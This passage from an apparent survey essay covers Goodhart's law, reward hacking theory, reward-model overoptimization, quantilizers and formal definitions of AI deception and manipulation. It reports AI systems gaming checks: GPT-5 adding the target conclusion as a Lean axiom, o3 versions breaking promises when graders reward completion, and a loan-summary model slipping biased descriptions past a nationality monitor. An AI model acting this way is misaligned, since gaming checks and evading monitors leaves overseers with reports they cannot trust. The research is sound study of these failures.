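Carey's last two games also suggest checking that the bad agent gains something by misbehaving, and repeating the test with slightly higher and slightly lower costs. The off-switch grid suggests writing a good agent too, and confirming that the environment gives it the information it needs to behave well.

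Nobody could write an agent that builds a helper and then stands still on the five boards that Turner and colleagues used, because no sequence of moves there does that. Attainable utility preservation's perfect record on those boards is therefore evidence about boxes, vases and switches, but not about helpers. On Armstrong's board, the bad agent's instructions to its helper take two lines. Checking whether the bad agent can be written takes very little effort and would have exposed this gap before anyone ran the tests, though it can't reveal a failure that nobody has identified.

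## How optimization finds the gaps in a definition

A definition that is right in nearly all cases can pass its tests, even in well-chosen environments. Whether being right in nearly all cases is good enough depends on how hard an optimizer searches among the systems that satisfy the definition.

Suppose a program generates policies at random, and all of them satisfy some definition of safety. One in a million is unsafe anyway, and the unsafe ones score higher at their task than any of the others. Someone who draws $n$ of these policies gets at least one unsafe policy with probability

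$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{n}.$$

Suppose one policy in a million meets the definition but is unsafe, and these unsafe policies score highest. A designer who examines 1,000 policies has about a 0.1% chance of seeing an unsafe one. A search that samples ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding one, and will select it because of its high score. The designer will therefore almost surely conclude that the definition works, even though the search will almost surely return an unsafe policy that meets it.

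Whether the search returns an unsafe policy depends on how such policies score as much as on how many there are. If they scored like all the others, the search would return one only about once in a million attempts. But breaking an unwritten rule often raises the score. The route that traps the box is two steps shorter than the safe one, and the car seller makes more sales by misleading customers.

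The designer would do better to examine the policy that the search returns than a random sample of policies, but only if people can see the fault. In the latent-knowledge problem they may miss it, because the best-scoring plans include the ones that fool whoever checks them.

### How a measure and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal it is meant to represent.

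In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the candidate with the highest measure probably has both a high goal value and a large positive error. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores 10 points above the mean on the measure will, on average, be only 5 points above the mean on the goal. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can allow for the expected shortfall. More selection still improves the goal, but by less than it raises the measure.

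In the extremal case, selection leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking the damage. Demski and Garrabrant think this kind of failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp and often comes with little warning.

The causal kind arises when optimizing changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without causing any learning. The adversarial kind arises when another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

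An unsafe policy that satisfies a safety definition is an extremal case if a search merely drifts into it, and an adversarial one if the system knows the criterion and looks for a way around it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, roughly how often very large errors occur. A definition that is slightly wrong in many cases may therefore be safer to optimize for than one that is disastrously wrong in one case in a million.

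### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy reward could ever make the true reward worse. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

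$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because even though it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a choice above one that is better for the owner.

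That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies has any "volume", meaning that it contains every small variation on some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them treats all the policies as equal. The proof is short if an agent may flip a coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on:

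1. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both.
2. Mixing these two in different proportions gives policies of every value in between. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore equals some mixture under the first function and some mixture under the second.
3. If those were different mixtures, one halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ under one function and worse under the other, which would make the functions hackable.
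4. So the mixtures are the same for every $\pi$, and both functions rank the policies in the same order.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on what happens at each step. It still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones. If the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But training usually adjusts a network's probabilities continuously, so this exception may not help much.

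Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It is a worst-case standard, since a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely the search is to reach that pair. A dishwashing reward can fail this standard because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although nobody expects a dishwashing robot to discover that policy.

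*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a way to correct a proxy and proves that the result isn't hackable under this definition.

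### How much optimization a learned measure can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a chatbot to score well on it. To measure the true score cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices.

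One way to optimize is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy likes best. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the resulting behaviour has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for 1,000 answers. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The gold score rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Simple regressional error would have slowed the improvement but never reversed it, so something else must have been involved. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

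More preference data reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They proved this in a simplified model and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

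Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, extra optimization can't bring real improvement and risks making things worse. Since $K$ is close to $\log n$ for best-of-$n$, the number of answers worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. That is a bad sign for a designer who has examined 1,000 policies and wants to search ten million. More data raises the ceiling on real improvement slowly, by only about 40% when going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

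The simplified model draws the quality of each answer from a bell curve, so it has no rare disasters like the one caused by the one-in-a-million policy. Aouad and colleagues mention a related 2026 model by Marklund and others, in which an agent that optimizes over a large set of outcomes fails catastrophically with high probability.

### Do language models look for the gaps?

Drawing policies at random is a slow way to find a gap in a definition, but a system that understands how its work will be scored could find a one-in-a-million exception by reasoning, perhaps on its first attempt.

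Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for signs of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want. To tell these apart, the team made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the documents for the other said the reverse.

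The models then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before seeing any documents, the late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time, so the difference came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded.

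A similar trend appeared in 14 coding tests about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence generally grew during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed relatively little. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and models with safety training may behave differently. But the trend is worrying for anyone who wants to train a system to satisfy a safety definition, because a model that follows the grader will do well where the grader applies the definition correctly but will still follow the grader where the definition is wrong.

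In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found much less exploitation. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and prove or disprove a conclusion. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could cheat by mistranslating a premise or adding an axiom. In some runs, Kim and colleagues told the model which answer to prove, right or wrong, and in others they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

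When the model wrote the translation and the proof together, it usually reported failure if it couldn't prove the answer honestly. Kim and colleagues classified 124 wrong answers and found that 95 came from faithful translations. They found no systematic gaming, but warn that their checks could have missed some.

The results were different when the model had to finalise its translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after the model had tried and failed to find a proof without adding axioms. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer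 Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and the AI judge missed the error. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

These results are compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues, because the models were under very different amounts of optimization pressure. Kim and colleagues gave each model a few attempts and no reward for a successful proof. Tan's model learned to exploit permissive contracts when it was trained with the verifier's verdict as its reward. In the gridworlds too, small language models' visible and hidden scores diverged only after training on the visible score. A model's good behaviour under light pressure is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave after training against the same definition.

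Some of these gaps are easy to close. Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *FVSpec* that an AI can get a proof past Lean by "changing the question", for instance by adding an axiom or weakening a hypothesis. Their benchmark records every axiom that a proof relies on, so a reviewer can spot an extra one. Because Lean can list these axioms, a designer can specify which ones to allow, which avoids the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem of banning tricks one by one. But there is no such list of the ways to mistranslate a sentence. Some of Dougherty and colleagues' own translations became trivial by accident. When their AI agent couldn't tell a function's return type, it chose a type with only one possible value, so any theorem stating that the function returned that value was automatically true.

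### True names

One response is to look for definitions that hold up under any amount of pressure. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls these "true names" in *Why Agent Foundations?*, and argues that they do exist. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and makes sure that the signal has zero correlation with the secret. This isn't enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 gives the secret away. The engineer should have required zero mutual information:

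$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = 0.$$

This holds only if the secret $X$ and the signal $Y$ are independent, in which case no analysis of the signal reveals anything about the secret.

Wentworth expects a true name to turn up in many different instances of a concept, much as Kosoy expects a good definition to apply more widely than anticipated. The real test of a proposed true name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people associate with the concept. Wentworth wants true names for goals, optimization and abstraction, and perhaps for human values or something that points to them.

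A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that in a physical device it is never exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility $U$ everywhere. If $\hat{x}$ is the best option by the proxy and $x^*$ the best in truth, then

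$$U(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; M(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; M(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

Optimizing the proxy, however hard, loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Such a proxy will usually be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, since it can still rank two nearly equal policies wrongly, but it is harmless when $\varepsilon$ is small. The definition with one exception in a million is almost perfect on average but fails this condition, which has to hold everywhere.

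The reply shows how accurate a definition must be, but not how to check that a definition is that accurate. Another commenter pointed out that a true name protects the engineer against unexpected ways of exploiting a known signal, but not against a signal nobody has thought of, such as the device's vibrations. The proofs about TLS failed in much the same way. Mutual information is also a convenient example, because honesty and human values may not have an equally exact formula.

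### Limiting the search

The other response is to accept that the definition has gaps and limit how hard an agent searches for them. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that limits its search in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the idea in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

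A maximizer picks the plan that it expects to make the most money. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$ of plans, such as the plans people might come up with. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c(x) \ge 0$ is the harm done by plan $x$, then

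$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has described. If one policy in a million is unsafe, sampling from the top 1% raises the risk to at most one in 10,000. Best-of-100 has the same bound, because it makes no candidate more than 100 times as likely. *When to use quantilization* adds that, in the original setting, quantilizers give the best guarantee available. It also defends the assumption that the base distribution is fairly safe. It argues that teachers may forget to list some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

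In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski prefers this approach to true names. He says Wentworth's idea "sounds like magic", though he doesn't think it is exactly wrong. A quantilizer needs very few assumptions about what a catastrophe is, which matters because any assumption could be wrong. It fails if the search becomes too intense, but the theory specifies the limit and keeps the agent below it.

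The guarantee weakens with repeated use. This table assumes the one-in-a-million example and independent choices:

| Where the agent samples from | Highest risk per choice | Highest risk over 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |

An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would soon use up its margin unless it sampled a whole long-term plan at once. Sampling whole plans would require a base distribution over long-term plans, which is harder to supply.

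The bound also limits good outcomes. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, sampling from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A quantilizer is therefore useful only when good plans are much more common in the base distribution than disasters. This may be true of everyday work but is less likely for problems that people have never solved.

The designer must also know how safe the base distribution is. If 1,000 random policies are all safe, the designer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are unsafe. Sampling from the top 1% multiplies that limit by 100, so the designer can only guarantee that the risk is below about 30%. To support the one-in-a-million figure, the designer would need to test about three million policies without a failure, or find an argument that doesn't rely on sampling.

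Better definitions would help here even if they aren't true names. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of unsafe policies in the base distribution and $r$ is the risk the designer will accept per choice, the agent can sample from any top fraction

$$q \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

If a definition let through one unsafe policy in a billion instead of one in a million, the agent could sample from the top 0.001% instead of the top 1%, with the same maximum risk of one in 10,000.

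## Definitions of deception and manipulation tested on hard cases

How many unsafe policies a definition lets through depends on which cases it gets wrong. Deception is a good concept for studying this because philosophers have collected hard cases of it since Augustine. The used-car example also left open how to define it, since the seller who truthfully mentions the March inspection satisfies two definitions of honesty and still misleads the customer.

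The goal is an AI that doesn't deceive people. The safety requirement is too permissive if its definition of deception leaves out some deceptive behavior, and too strict if the definition includes behavior that isn't deceptive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Applying this to a machine requires definitions of belief and intention. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues supplied both in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition of deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and apply it to a small game.

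### A weak defender and an attacker

The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what influences what and which facts each player observes before deciding. The chance events have known probabilities, and each player chooses a policy to maximize its own expected payoff.

In the example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the defender knows which. The defender stands its ground or retreats, and the attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it stands its ground when strong or retreats when weak.

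Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. The defender's payoffs are then:

| Defender | Stands | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

Both types of defender do better by standing. Since every defender stands, the attacker learns nothing from this, and sparing the defender is the right choice nine times in ten. In the remaining one in ten cases, the defender is bluffing. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

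### The definition clause by clause

Let $\varphi$ be a statement such as "the defender is strong". A sender $S$ deceives a target $T$ about $\varphi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
3. $S$ doesn't believe $\varphi$.

An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\varphi$ is false. If $D$ is its actual decision, and $D_\varphi$ and $D_{\neg\varphi}$ are the decisions it would make after those two observations, then

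$$D = D_{\varphi} \quad\text{and}\quad D \neq D_{\neg\varphi}.$$

The attacker does not attack a weak defender. It would have done the same if it had seen that the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the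 car.

For a policy $\pi$, an alternative $\hat\pi$ and a set of outcomes $Y$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y=Y_{\pi}}\big].$$

The right-hand side is what the agent would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ were fixed as they would be under $\pi$. $Y$ must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. The full version fixes outcomes only in the situations where the agent intended them.

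The defender expects $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ from always standing. The honest policy, retreating when weak, is worth 2.8 because the attacker would attack. If the attacker were certain to hold back, the honest policy would be worth 3. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack.

The third clause holds because, strangely, the defender has no belief about its own strength under the definition, even though it has observed that strength. It has no such belief because it stands whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength.

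### Seven hard cases

| Case | Does $S$ intentionally cause the decision? | Does $T$ have a false belief? | Does $S$ lack that belief? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller mentions the March inspection, and the customer buys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller lies about the brakes, but the customer knows better and leaves | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weak defender stands its ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
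| Seller keeps quiet about the brakes, and the customer buys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller trusts an odometer that someone has wound back | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seller moves a car out of the hail, and a customer decides it has gone and leaves | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seller avoids reading the repair record and calls the brakes fine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition handles the misleading truth correctly because it doesn't depend on whether the seller's statement is true. This matters in practice. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe a deceptive game character that used misdirection instead of fabrication 95.8% of the time. They point out that fact-checking can't detect misdirection.

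A failed lie isn't deception, because "deceive", unlike "lie", implies success. This is correct English but unhelpful for safety, since an AI that lies every day to an overseer who always catches it would satisfy a rule against deceiving people. The designer would have to forbid attempts as well, or keep the older requirement that the AI assert only what it believes.

The bluff is deception under the definition even though the attacker knows that one defender in ten is weak. Fallis and Lewis make a similar point about poker in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, where a big bet can make an opponent fold without fully convincing them. Most people would call that deception too.

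Silence is a harder case. The diagram represents keeping quiet as another value of the seller's decision, so the definition treats it like speech. That seems right when the seller keeps quiet about failed brakes. But suppose the seller would accept \$4,000 and doesn't say so, and the buyer offers \$5,000, assuming the seller wouldn't take less. All three clauses hold, yet few people expect sellers to reveal their lowest price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether hiding the truth is deceiving someone or only keeping them ignorant. In these two cases, the answer seems to depend on what the buyer is entitled to know, which the diagram doesn't include.

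Under the definition, the honest error isn't deception because the seller believes the odometer. Moving the car isn't deception either, because the seller didn't want the customer to leave. But the definition is limited because it covers only outcomes the agent wants. An AI that foresees its summary will mislead the reader, but has no interest in what the reader does, isn't deceiving anyone under it. The law can be stricter. For example, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money is a murderer even if the deaths were only a side effect.

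The seller who avoids the repair record resembles Michael in an example from philosophy. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception because Michael doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe. The 2023 definition does, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood. It still excludes an agent that has sincerely come to believe whatever it benefits from asserting. *Truthful AI* raised this possibility about honesty.

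### Two cases the definition gets wrong

The definition does well on cases that philosophers had already discussed, so new ones are worth looking for. Suppose a seller truthfully tells a customer that a car is cheap. The customer buys it assuming there is a spare tyre in the boot, and would not have bought it otherwise. There is no spare tyre, but the seller has never looked in the boot and would have given the same pitch either way.

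The seller intentionally caused the purchase, the customer has a false belief, and the seller doesn't share it. All three clauses hold, so by this definition the seller has deceived the customer about a tyre that neither of them mentioned. The definition is too strict because no clause connects the seller's action to the false belief. We could fix this by requiring, much as the traditional definition does, that the customer wouldn't have had the belief if the seller had acted differently. The misleading truth and the bluff would still count as deception.

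That repair does not fix the other case. An airline's crew always asks passengers to fasten their seat belts, and the passengers do so only when asked. They know that rough air is unlikely, but a belt is a small nuisance and a fall could be serious. On a smooth flight, they act as though they had observed rough air ahead, and they would have left their belts off if they had observed smooth air instead. Under the definition, they therefore "believe" that rough air is coming. The crew wants the belts fastened and makes the announcement whatever the weather, so under the definition it has no belief about rough air. The definition therefore implies that the crew deceives its passengers on every smooth flight.

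This problem arises because the definition of belief infers what people believe from one decision, and a cautious person often acts as though something unlikely were true. A better test would use several decisions with different stakes, such as whether a passenger would bet at even odds that the air will be rough. That would require a larger game and a threshold for how confident a person must be before we call it belief.

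### Experiments with trained agents

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive, and compared two methods. Path-specific objectives train the sender as if its actions had no influence on the target. Shielding starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better-scoring one only after checking that the new policy isn't deceptive in any possible situation.

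In the defender game, an agent trained without shielding or path-specific objectives learned to bluff, while agents trained with either method learned the best honest policy. In a second game, the sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to a target, who bets on which number the sender saw. Usually the sender gains when the target is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up. The target still does best by trusting the reports. The agent trained with shielding again learned the best honest policy. The agent trained with path-specific objectives learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the target.

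The games are tiny, the target's policy is fixed, and checking every situation would be impractical in a realistic environment. The shield also uses the 2023 definition to decide what counts as deceptive, so the experiments show that an algorithm can enforce the definition, but not that the definition is right. A good further test would add a way to mislead the target that the definition misses, and see whether the trained agent finds it.

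### Testing the intentions of language models

Ward and colleagues also define intention in a way that doesn't require knowing an agent's goals. A researcher guarantees an outcome, and if the agent changes its behaviour in response, that outcome counts as intended. They prove that this definition matches the original for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

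One test of a definition of intention uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin wasn't what it intended. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route.

The same method gives plausible results for GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention.

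Ward and colleagues also report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make" it. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user was guaranteed to know how, the test awkwardly implies that it had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. The added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 notice what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The test requires changing one fact and leaving the model's beliefs and goals alone, but a sentence in a prompt may change all of them.

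Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find the same problem in tests of whether models lie. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes. They argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples of deceptive and honest behaviour needed to check a deception detector.

Deliberate deception can be hard to distinguish from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications, with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this each time or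 just acquired a habit. The 2023 definition doesn't clearly settle the question, because it concerns systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects, and this model might adapt only after retraining.

Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a part in a fictional scenario, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that a falsehood told in fiction or role-play isn't a lie. Under the 2023 definition, a model that misleads an imaginary manager deceives nobody, because no real target holds a false belief or makes a decision. Researchers run such tests to learn whether the model would mislead a real manager, and the definition doesn't help them infer this from the results.

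### Deception without intention

Biologists also need a definition of deception, but theirs can't depend on intentions, because fireflies deceive each other without having any. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed one in 2010. Under his definition, a signal is misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state of the world or raises it for a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically in a way that benefits them and harms the receiver.

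Fallis and Lewis examine this definition using a mating game. A female lives on land, in water or in both, with equal probability, and sends the male a signal about her type. He then chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
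| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose land-dwelling and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send another. After the shared signal, the male thinks the female is equally likely to be land-dwelling or amphibious, and he chooses the beach. If she is amphibious, she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Her signal has also raised the probability he assigns to the wrong type, land-dwelling, from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms's definition therefore counts her signal as deceptive.

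Fallis and Lewis reply with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over an empty cup. Your probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though one of them is also empty. You know more than before, so nobody has misled you. The amphibious female's signal changes the male's probabilities in the same way. Fallis and Lewis would instead call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

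They also reject Skyrms's way of measuring benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In another of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and the sender would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so the signal counts as beneficial. But an uninformative signal would have earned 12, so sending the misleading one was a mistake that the sender would tend to stop making. They would also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, since people tell white lies to be kind.

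Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, raises a different objection, that Skyrms's definition and others like it count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a definition with a related fault. It disregards intentions and counts a system as deceptive if its signals lead people to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. Read literally, this counts the seller who trusted the odometer as deceptive, if the customer bought the car because of the low mileage. Fallis and Lewis would require the benefit to explain why the seller sends such signals, which would exclude a single lucky mistake.

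### Two definitions that reject each other's examples

Fallis and Lewis give their own example of clear deception in the mating game. Land-dwelling females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, while amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the probability he assigns to her living on land rises to 7/9. His beliefs become less accurate, and she gets the highest payoff available.

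The 2023 definition doesn't count this as deception. A male who had observed that she lived on land would choose dry land. This male chooses the beach, so he isn't acting as though he had observed it, and he has no false belief about her type.

The opposite happens with the bluffing defender. The attacker assigns probability 0.9 to the defender being strong, both before the game and after seeing the defender stand. Since this probability hasn't changed, by Fallis and Lewis's standard nobody has misled the attacker. Yet Sahbane and colleagues use this example to illustrate deception.

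Each definition therefore excludes the other's standard example. One requires a change in what the target does, and the other requires a change in how accurate the target's probabilities are. Neither seems sufficient alone, because the male is worse informed even though he doesn't act on the falsehood, and the attacker would have learned the truth if the defender had behaved honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a version of the traditional definition that covers the attacker, because it allows that someone can deceive a person by causing them to keep believing something false.

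The same issue arises with fireflies. A female of one species imitates the mating signal of another, lures in a male and eats him. When the trick is new, it misleads him. Once males have evolved to allow for it, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accepted that the signal is then no longer deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this conclusion to an executive's suggestion that lies may not really be lies if everyone knows about them. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later offered a new account of what signals mean, under which the imitation does deceive.

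This dispute arises because the models assume that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's real strategy. That assumption is reasonable after many generations of evolution, but not when someone is using a new AI system. *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) drops it in a security setting. The attacker misunderstands the game itself, for example by mistaking a decoy computer for a real one, and the defender exploits the mistake without revealing it.

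McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* instead compares a sender with the rest of its population. As Fallis and Lewis describe the resulting definition, deceivers use a signal differently from the average sender. They object that, under this definition, no deception could occur if every sender used the same misleading strategy. This would be a serious gap for AI, since a company may run millions of copies of one model.

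### When influence becomes manipulation

A person can manipulate someone without deceiving them, so a designer may want to rule out manipulation too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four elements in existing definitions:

- **Incentive:** changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
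- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

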